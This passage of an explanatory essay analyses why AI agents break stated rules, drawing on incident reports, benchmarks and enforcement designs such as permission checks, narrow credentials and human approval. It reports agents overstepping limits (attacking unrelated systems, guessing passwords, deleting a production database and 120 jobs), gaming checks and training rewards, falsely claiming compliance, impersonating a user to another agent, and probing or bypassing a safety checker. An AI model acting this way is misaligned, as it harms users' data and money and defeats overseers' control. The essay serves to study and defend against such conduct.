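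A third model, an internal research model, attacked unrelated systems after its assigned target shut down and it could no longer complete the exercise. In replays, Anthropic removed the pressure by adding a command that let the model end an impossible task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns in every replay that started from the shutdown. When replays started later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them.

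Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely outside these unusual conditions, but milder versions are more common in training. Anthropic used a model to look for training episodes in which Claude recognized a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then violated the constraint. That model flagged between 2.0% and 2.7% of episodes late in the training of five recent models. For Mythos 5, the most common argument was that the tests wouldn't check (42.1% of the flagged episodes). These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because some of the training tasks had poorly enforced rules. But the episodes show that models sometimes break a rule right after acknowledging it.

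### Workarounds in everyday tasks

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports less serious cases, which the company says had minimal real-world impact. In some, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool.

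A model that takes such a detour has evidently run into the restriction, but it may have mistaken the restriction for a technical fault and so missed the rule. People often work around faulty software, and an error alone doesn't show whether someone meant to keep the user out. One test would be to change the error message to "You are not allowed to access this page" and see whether the detours stop.

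Other cases could be either misses or overrides. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a police form saying it might have information about a murder. In a separate incident, a model that had been instructed to stop before submitting forms on a government website submitted them. It may have lost track of the instruction or treated submission as part of doing the job properly.

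Fable 5.1 invented an approval before deleting a job. This also resembles biased reasoning, because the model had mentioned the deletion before it invented the approval. Anthropic's monitoring rarely found such cases.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another way to study the question is to look at how errors vary when a model repeats the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

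error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behavior is from the correct behavior. Variance is how much individual runs differ from that average. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = (sum of variance over all tasks) / (sum of error over all tasks)

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its errors show no consistent direction.

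The measure is easy to work out for a single rule. Count a violation as 1 and compliance as 0, so that the correct value is 0. If the assistant breaks the rule on a certain request with probability p, its average is p, and measuring error by squares gives

error = p, bias² = p², variance = p × (1 − p)

Error-incoherence for that request is therefore 1 − p. Suppose the shop receives 100 kinds of request equally often. If the assistant always breaks the rule on one kind and never on the others, its violation rate is 1% and its error-incoherence is 0. If it breaks the rule 1% of the time on every kind, its violation rate is still 1%, but its error-incoherence is 99%.

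Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Error-incoherence, the share of a model's errors that comes from variance, rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question. Runs with longer than usual reasoning were more incoherent than shorter ones, although about as accurate. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

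The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will tend to look like industrial accidents rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This supports the view that chance matters more to rule-breaking in long sessions. But they tested models from 2025 on tasks with known right answers, and none measured whether an agent kept a standing rule. They also expect bias to dominate when training rewards the wrong thing. Anthropic suspects that this contributed to its incidents, since some training tasks rewarded cheating or could not be solved without it.

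Inconsistent behavior also isn't necessarily accidental. Suppose the assistant pays out in 5% of runs of one request, each time after writing that the customer's patience matters more than the rule. Its error-incoherence is 95%, yet every violation is an override. If a summary has dropped the rule, the assistant may pay out in every run, which is a perfectly consistent error but not an override. The measure helps separate chance from a stable disposition, but it doesn't show whether the assistant missed the rule or overrode it.

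*Unfinished-Bench* allows a rough test of consistency because each agent did the same task with and without pressure. For the six models that broke rules most, the published counts imply that agents that broke a document's rule without pressure broke it again with pressure in 95% of cases, compared with 56% for agents that had complied without pressure. If there were no stable differences between models or tasks, both figures would be about 80%. The gap suggests that agents are disposed to break rules in particular situations, but it doesn't show which features of those situations matter.

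Chance can also explain why a model complies. Near the end of its incident, Anthropic's internal research model recognized the name of a real company and stopped the attack. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent chance to stop at each step, it would probably have stopped eventually, but if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

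### Why a confession proves little

Replit's agent wrote its confession after it had deleted the database, when it was describing both the deletion and the rule. It could have written the same confession if the rule had dropped out of its context before the deletion and the user had then quoted it in a complaint. It could also have done so after misreading the rule or randomly sampling a bad output. A confession like this therefore doesn't establish that the agent knew the rule and ignored it, though people often read it that way.

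In Anthropic's investigation, such answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When they paused Opus 4.7's transcript and asked whether it was authorized to access the company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, it acknowledged every time that it had none. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the researchers described its answer as a private note. Only that description had changed, so at least some of Mythos 5's answers can't be straightforward reports of what it believed.

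Models also confess to things they didn't do. Anthropic put newer models into the same transcripts and asked them about the reasoning as if it were their own. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 admitted bias in nearly all of their answers, although other models had written the transcripts. They were right that the reasoning was biased, but they knew this from reading the text, as any outsider could. A model that confesses to its own violation may be doing the same, in which case its confession tells us no more about the cause than an outsider's reading would.

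Anthropic made a related mistake. In July, it said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

Agents' claims that they followed a rule are no more reliable than their admissions that they broke one. In the sample of 178 violations from *Unfinished-Bench*, agents falsely reported that they had followed the rule in 60 cases and disclosed the violation in 67. A company that relied on its agents' accounts would therefore miss many violations and might misunderstand the causes of those it found.

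Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterward, because hindsight can't have shaped the reasoning. It can still be incomplete or misleading. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor could read the model's reasoning, in which the model kept insisting that the internet was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

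### Separating the causes of one incident

A company that has saved the full input can investigate a violation by replaying it. Suppose the shop wants to know why its assistant paid out $140. It replays the unchanged input 200 times, and the assistant pays again in 40% of the runs, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. That rate is too high for the payment to have been a rare accident, so something in the text makes it likely.

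The shop should next restore the rule if it is missing, or repeat it if it isn't. It should test this at several points before the payment, because Anthropic's reminder worked much better in the last message than three turns earlier. If the rule was missing and returning it to its original place stops the payments, its absence probably caused them. If only a reminder in the last message works, the task or the assistant's earlier replies may be weakening the rule's effect.

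Rewording the rule tests whether the assistant misunderstood it. The new version should clarify the point in doubt, for example by stating that the limit applies even when no manager is on duty, but it should not be more emphatic.

To test for pressure, the shop can remove the instruction to settle every complaint within one chat, or give the assistant a permitted way to stop, such as passing the case to the next shift. The shop should also test a neutral change of similar length, since any edit can alter the output. Lee and colleagues ran a similar control in which the harness sent only the notice that normally preceded its instruction to continue. In 23 of 24 comparisons, violations under this control did not differ significantly from those in runs without pressure.

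Combining the changes is more informative than making them one at a time. The results might look like this, with invented payment rates:

| | Pressure kept | Pressure removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 40% | 6% |
| Rule reworded to cover the manager's absence | 31% | 2% |

Rewording the rule helps a little here, but removing the pressure helps far more, so the shop should review its instruction about settling complaints before it rewrites the refund rule. If the top-right and bottom-left figures were swapped, unclear wording would be the better explanation.

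Replays need simulated tools, because an agent with access to the real database could delete it again, and a model that notices the simulation may behave differently. The starting point also matters. A replay that begins just before the payment includes everything the assistant has already said, such as a promise to refund the customer, and the assistant may continue in that direction regardless of the rule. Starting some replays before the promise would show whether the assistant was already likely to break the rule or became likely to do so only after making the promise.

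## Whether a rule can be made dependable from inside the model

A replay may show why the shop's assistant paid out one $140 refund, but the next violation could have a different cause, so the shop would prefer a remedy that covers all of them. People who build agents disagree about what that remedy is. Some expect better models and training to make violations so rare that they stop mattering. Others think ordinary software around the model has to enforce any rule that must never be broken. Anthropic trains models and so has reason to favor the first answer, but it tells its own users to rely on software to prevent anything that must never happen.

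### Training for compliance

After pretraining, a developer can reward a model directly for following instructions. This is easiest when a program can check the result, as with "reply in under eighty words" or "include the order number". The model writes a group of answers to the same request, the program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the better answers more likely. In one common method, the strength of the push on answer i is

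Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the answer's reward and r̄ is the average reward of the group. A positive number makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

The refund rule suits this method because a program can compare every refund in a simulated shop with the manager's records. If two of eight attempts pay without approval, the average reward is 0.75, so Aᵢ is 0.25 for each compliant attempt and −0.75 for each violation, and training makes the compliant attempts more likely and the violations less likely. But if all eight comply, every Aᵢ is zero and training on them does not reinforce the rule. A group of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of containing at least one violation when the violation rate is 1%, but only a 0.6% chance when the rate is 0.01%. Progress therefore slows as violations become rare, unless the developer can find the situations in which the model still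 fails.

A program also rewards only what it checks. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that a small fraction of its tasks opened with a login screen but supplied no password, so a model did better if it guessed one. The company then tested its models on login screens in environments that hadn't shown this problem. All of them guessed passwords in every run, and in about 20% of runs Mythos 5.1 attempted something more extreme. Anthropic found that around half of the computer-use environments rewarded some kind of hack or made one possible, and withdrew them for repair. Similarly, a checker for the refund assistant that rewarded customer satisfaction without checking the manager's records would train the assistant to skip the manager.

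Other training teaches a model which instructions take priority. The developer builds conversations in which a user's message conflicts with the system prompt, and rewards the model for obeying the system prompt. For the shop, the typical conflict is a customer asking in good faith for an exception "just this once". The training data also needs conversations without a conflict, or the model may learn to distrust users in general.

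Models can be trained to give some messages priority over others, but it is unclear how well this works. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) cites one study that proposed such training and another that found these rankings unreliable, because models responded more to signs of authority or expertise than to a message's formal rank. Ranking messages also doesn't obviously help when the pressure to break a rule comes only from the task and no message contradicts the rule.

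### Newer models and longer reasoning

In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) compared 13 models on 600 business queries. The three researchers work at Yellow.ai, which sells AI for customer service. Each model played one of five support agents, with written rules about scope, format, tone and procedure, and answered from excerpts of a knowledge base. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the violations. The table shows eight of the results.

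| Model | Violations in 600 replies | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 660 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 731 | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 782 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,061 | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,077 | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 1,121 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,202 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,330 | 76% |

GPT-5 broke 41% fewer rules than the older GPT-4o, but even GPT-5 averaged more than one violation per reply. Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini were equally accurate, but GPT-4.1 mini broke nearly 50% more rules, so following instructions is partly a separate skill from getting the answer right. The violation counts depend on Sonnet 4's grading. Tripathi and colleagues chose it because it agreed best with human judges on a sample, but it also graded its own answers, which ranked third. All the models compared are now old.

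In principle, reasoning lets the refund assistant restate its limit and compare 140 with 100 before it calls the tool. The cleanest evidence on reasoning comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Tripathi and colleagues tested with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, its violations fell from 1,202 to 1,094, or by 9%. But DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, broke far more rules than Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, which didn't reason. That result, from the paper's own table, contradicts its conclusion that reasoning models consistently did better than the others.

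Reasoning can also help a model justify breaking a rule. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, Claude Opus 5 received a reminder that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn, and that earlier approvals didn't carry over to new actions. In the reasoning Anthropic published, the model restated the reminder, then decided that the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" already counted as confirmation. It deleted 120 jobs. A model that didn't write out its reasoning might also have deleted them, but this one used its reasoning to find an exception.

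### The trend in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's automated audit includes a score for ignoring explicit constraints, meaning appropriate limits that an operator or user states in the prompt. Two successive system cards compare new models with their predecessors on this score.

| System card | Ignoring explicit constraints | Waiting for required approval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, July 2026 | About as often as Opus 4.8, slightly more than Mythos 5 | As good as earlier models or better |
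| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Significantly less than earlier models | Slightly worse than Opus 5 |

The trend is downward but uneven. The two columns moved in opposite directions, although a layman would say both measure how well the model obeys the rules. The company also expanded its list of scenarios from about 1,600 to about 2,100 between the two cards, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

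Anthropic's figures on cheating in training are easier to compare. In a large set of coding environments, earlier models from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 cheated successfully and were rewarded for it in 0.12% to 0.44% of episodes. Mythos 5.1 did so in about 0.06%. Attempts were far more common. In the environments that recent models share, they occurred in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. Some of those attempts may be harmless, because whether it is wrong to look outside the task's materials often depends on the context. Still, successful cheating is rare partly because the environments keep it from being rewarded.

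The trend in these numbers gives some support to the view that training will solve the problem, but an audit can't prove that the remaining rate is tiny. Anthropic says that no feasible number of investigations could characterize the rarest behaviors well, and it regards this as an inherent limit of such tests.

### Whether reliability keeps up with accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more accurate. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. (The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24.) Each model tried each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

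One of their twelve measures is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a task with a frequency of p, its consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. The overall reliability score averages consistency with robustness, which includes coping with a rephrased request, and predictability, which is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

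Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task.

The overall score, though it looks discouraging for anyone relying on better models, leaves out rule-breaking. The researchers measured that separately on the airline tasks, where agents had to get amounts right, verify identities, make no unauthorized changes and resist attempts to get around the policy. The newest models broke markedly fewer rules, and the most capable model from each company complied best. The study therefore partly supports those who expect better models to break fewer rules, which is what matters most to the shop.

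The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to difficulty with precise numbers. A language model judged the violations. Each model was tested in only 130 conversations, with five runs of each of 26 tasks. By the usual calculation for tests with no failures, a model that broke no rules in 130 conversations could still have a violation rate of about 2%.

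Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still score well. They cite the American aviation standard, which aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody could establish a rate that low for an agent by watching it work.

### Rearranging the instructions

Users who can't retrain a model can still rewrite its instructions, and there is plenty of advice on how to lay them out. McMillan tested some of this advice on Claude Code in an experiment covering 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions. A project file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". Without the rule, the agent never wrote this comment (0 of 1,669 functions), so any it did write were responses to the file. The results below are for Claude Sonnet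 4.6.

| What McMillan varied | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length of the file: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Place of the rule, in five steps from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of instruction files: one, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| A contradicting rule in another file: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. The evidence that length and contradiction made no difference is fairly strong. For the rule's place and the number of files, the experiment could rule out only effects larger than about six percentage points. Even 500 lines may be too short to matter next to all the code an agent reads and writes in a session.

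The task mattered much more. Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 71.3% of functions when it built a new dashboard and to 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. In the dashboard's component files, it dropped from 98% among the first three functions to 14% among the sixteenth to twenty-third. McMillan noticed this decline only after seeing the data, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline, so the result needs to be replicated. It also fits poorly with Gamage's finding that compliance declines for prohibitions but not for requirements, because this rule was a requirement and each function with the comment should have served as an example for the next.

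A short script could enforce the rule discussed here. If the script rejected any change that lacked the comment, every function in the accepted code would have the comment, even with the same model and the same file. Moving a rule to the top of the file, or pinning it so that it survives compaction, still leaves it as text that the model can disregard.

### Masking forbidden tokens

The most direct way for software to intervene is to change the draw itself. In constrained decoding, the developer writes a grammar, a formal description of every output the software will accept. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to an acceptable output and sets the scores of all the others to minus infinity. If S is the set of allowed tokens, the new probabilities are

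P′(i) = P(i) / (sum of P(j) for all j in S) for a token in S, and 0 for any other

The last section on chance relied on the fact that the exponential of a finite score is never zero. Masking sets a forbidden token's probability to exactly zero, so the token can't appear however often the model runs.

Suppose the refund assistant writes its tool calls under a grammar that allows only whole-dollar amounts from 1 to 100. It is about to write 140 and has produced a 1 and a 4. Any further digit would take the amount above 100, so the software masks all ten digits and the number has to end there. The customer gets $14, which obeys the grammar, but masking only restricted what the model could write and didn't change the $140 refund it was attempting.

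A better design would mask the name of the refund tool whenever the order costs more than $100 and the shop has no approval on record. If the model gave the refund tool a probability of 90%, a request to the manager 6% and an ordinary reply 4%, masking the tool would raise the last two to 60% and 40%. The mask would also block a legitimate $20 refund on an expensive order. A grammar that checks each call separately would let the assistant refund $70 twice, for a total of $140.

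### Checking a refund before the money moves

A permission check sits between the model's request and the action. For the shop, it could work like this:

1. The assistant writes a request to refund $140 on order 1182.
2. The refund tool ignores the chat and looks up the order in the shop's own records.
3. It adds the $140 to everything the shop has already refunded on that order, including store credit.
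4. If the total is above $100, it looks for a record in which a manager approved at least that total for that order. Only a manager's login can create such a record.
5. If it finds one, it pays. Otherwise it pays nothing and returns an error, which the harness adds to the assistant's context.

Let R be the total refunded on an order and M the highest total that a manager has approved for it, or zero if nobody has approved anything. The tool then guarantees that

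R ≤ max($100, M)

R starts at zero, so the statement is true before the first refund. The tool makes a payment only if the statement will still be true afterwards, so the statement stays true after any number of payments. The proof doesn't depend on the model's behavior, so it holds even if the assistant invents an approval, follows a bad precedent, loses the rule in a summary, misunderstands "refund" or draws an unlucky token, and the shop doesn't need to know which of these happened.

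The proof depends on the rest of the system. The tool must handle requests for the same order one at a time, or two simultaneous refunds of $70 could both pass the check before either payment is recorded. The assistant must have no other way to send money. The code must also be correct, but a programmer can test a dozen lines far more thoroughly than anyone can test a model.

Within those limits, the shop can be sure that no refund above $100 goes out without a recorded approval. It can't be sure that the manager was right to approve it, or that a customer who received $90 was owed that much. The check also doesn't cover what the assistant writes. The tool may refuse the payment while the assistant tells the customer, "Your $140 is on its way." Air Canada had to pay because of what its chatbot wrote, not because of an unauthorized transfer. The shop could block every reply that contains both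 "refund" and an amount above $100, but that filter would miss "you'll get every cent back" and wrongly block "I can't refund $140 without a manager."

### What a credential can reach

A check on the refund tool is of little use if the agent can get to the money another way. Something similar happened in the nine-second deletion mentioned earlier, in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the job.

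Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete the live database. Deleting it took one command, which the hosting company, Railway, carried out immediately.

*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes the agent's written rules as banning destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The agent later quoted the rule as applying to "git commands", which manage versions of code. Read literally, that doesn't cover a request to a hosting company, so unclear wording may have contributed. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which would make the deletion a factual mistake. Both statements come from the agent's explanation after the event and prove little about the cause. But a token that could only change domains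 would have prevented the deletion whatever the cause.

Abdelwahab responded for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but programs that deleted one through its API did not. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. The deletion had also made the backups look unavailable, so PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old copy. Railway eventually recovered the data, two days later according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. In the meantime, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

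Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that every token had full powers. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or project, some limited to one environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token made the broadest kind the easiest to get. Both may have a point, because a token limited to staging would have saved the live database but would still have let the agent delete things in staging, and Crane also wanted limits on the type of action.

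A narrow credential or an undo period lowers the expected loss, n × p × D, by reducing D, the damage per violation, but leaves p unchanged. The shop could give its assistant a login that works only for the customer in the current chat and can pay out at most $500 a day. Even if the assistant approved every request, the shop would then lose no more than $500 a day in refunds, as long as the assistant couldn't reach a stronger login. Railway's connection for agents offers only a fixed set of tools, which rules out actions outside that set. But an agent can still use a permitted tool at the wrong moment, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set prevents an agent from going rogue is too strong.

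### Asking a person first

When actions are too varied for a fixed limit, the harness can pause and ask a person. The approval has to come through a channel the model can't write to. In the case of the 120 deleted jobs, only text required confirmation, and the model interpreted it in a way that let it go ahead. If the system had shown the user a list of the jobs and waited for a click, the model could not have deleted them without approval, however it interpreted "clean up the batch".

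Crane proposes requiring a person to type the volume's name, or to approve the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name is a weak safeguard because an agent can type it too. A message to the manager's phone is better, as long as the agent can't read the manager's messages.

Agents have impersonated people to each other. Anthropic's monitoring found a case in which Fable 5.1 asked a second agent to post a code review. The second agent refused because a message from another agent didn't count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then tried to start a new agent with an instruction that began "I am", followed by the user's name, and claimed that the user had written the review. The user had only typed "post". An automated check blocked the attempt.

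Asking for confirmation takes time, and sometimes nobody is there to answer. In McMillan's experiment, where no one could reply, Claude Opus 4.7 responded to 38 of 150 coding requests with a question and so produced no code for those requests. Similarly, if every large refund needed a manager's approval, a customer who contacted the shop at night would have to wait. If the refund were for a recalled lamp that might catch fire, the delay would hurt both the customer and the shop.

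Frequent approval requests also wear people out. Suppose the assistant sends the manager 1,000 refund requests a month, 10 of which should be refused. Reading them properly, at two minutes each, would take about 33 hours. Because 99% of the requests are good, the manager has good reason to start clicking "approve" without reading. Every refund above $100 would still have a recorded approval, so the guarantee would technically hold even though all 10 bad refunds went out. The shop would probably do better to raise the limit and ask less often, or to hold large refunds for a day so that someone can cancel them.

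### Rules that no program can express

Rules like "be fair to customers" and "don't promise what we can't deliver" can't be written as code, because no field in the shop's database records whether a sentence is misleading. The usual substitute is a second model that checks each reply before the customer sees it. This helps, but the second model can also be wrong.

Suppose 0.2% of the assistant's replies contain a misleading promise, and the checker catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of good replies. Out of 100,000 replies, 200 are misleading and 20 of those get through. The checker also stops 998 good ones, so about 85% of its alarms are false. A stricter setting would catch more bad replies but also raise more false alarms.

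The 90% is useful only if the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's. Two models with similar training may find the same promise acceptable, so the checker may miss the replies that the assistant gets wrong. Similarly, all five judges in the tests by Barres and colleagues approved of the workdays that included the early offer to the advertiser.

A capable agent may also treat the checker as an obstacle. When a model-based check wrongly blocked a proposed code change, an early version of Opus 5 ran the checker on its own machine and fed it parts of the text until it found what had triggered the block. During an outage of another such check, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script that would run any command placed in a text file, so that future outages wouldn't delay it. Anthropic rarely found such workarounds, and they served the user's task. But the shop would need to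 keep the checker out of the assistant's reach and block replies whenever the checker is down.
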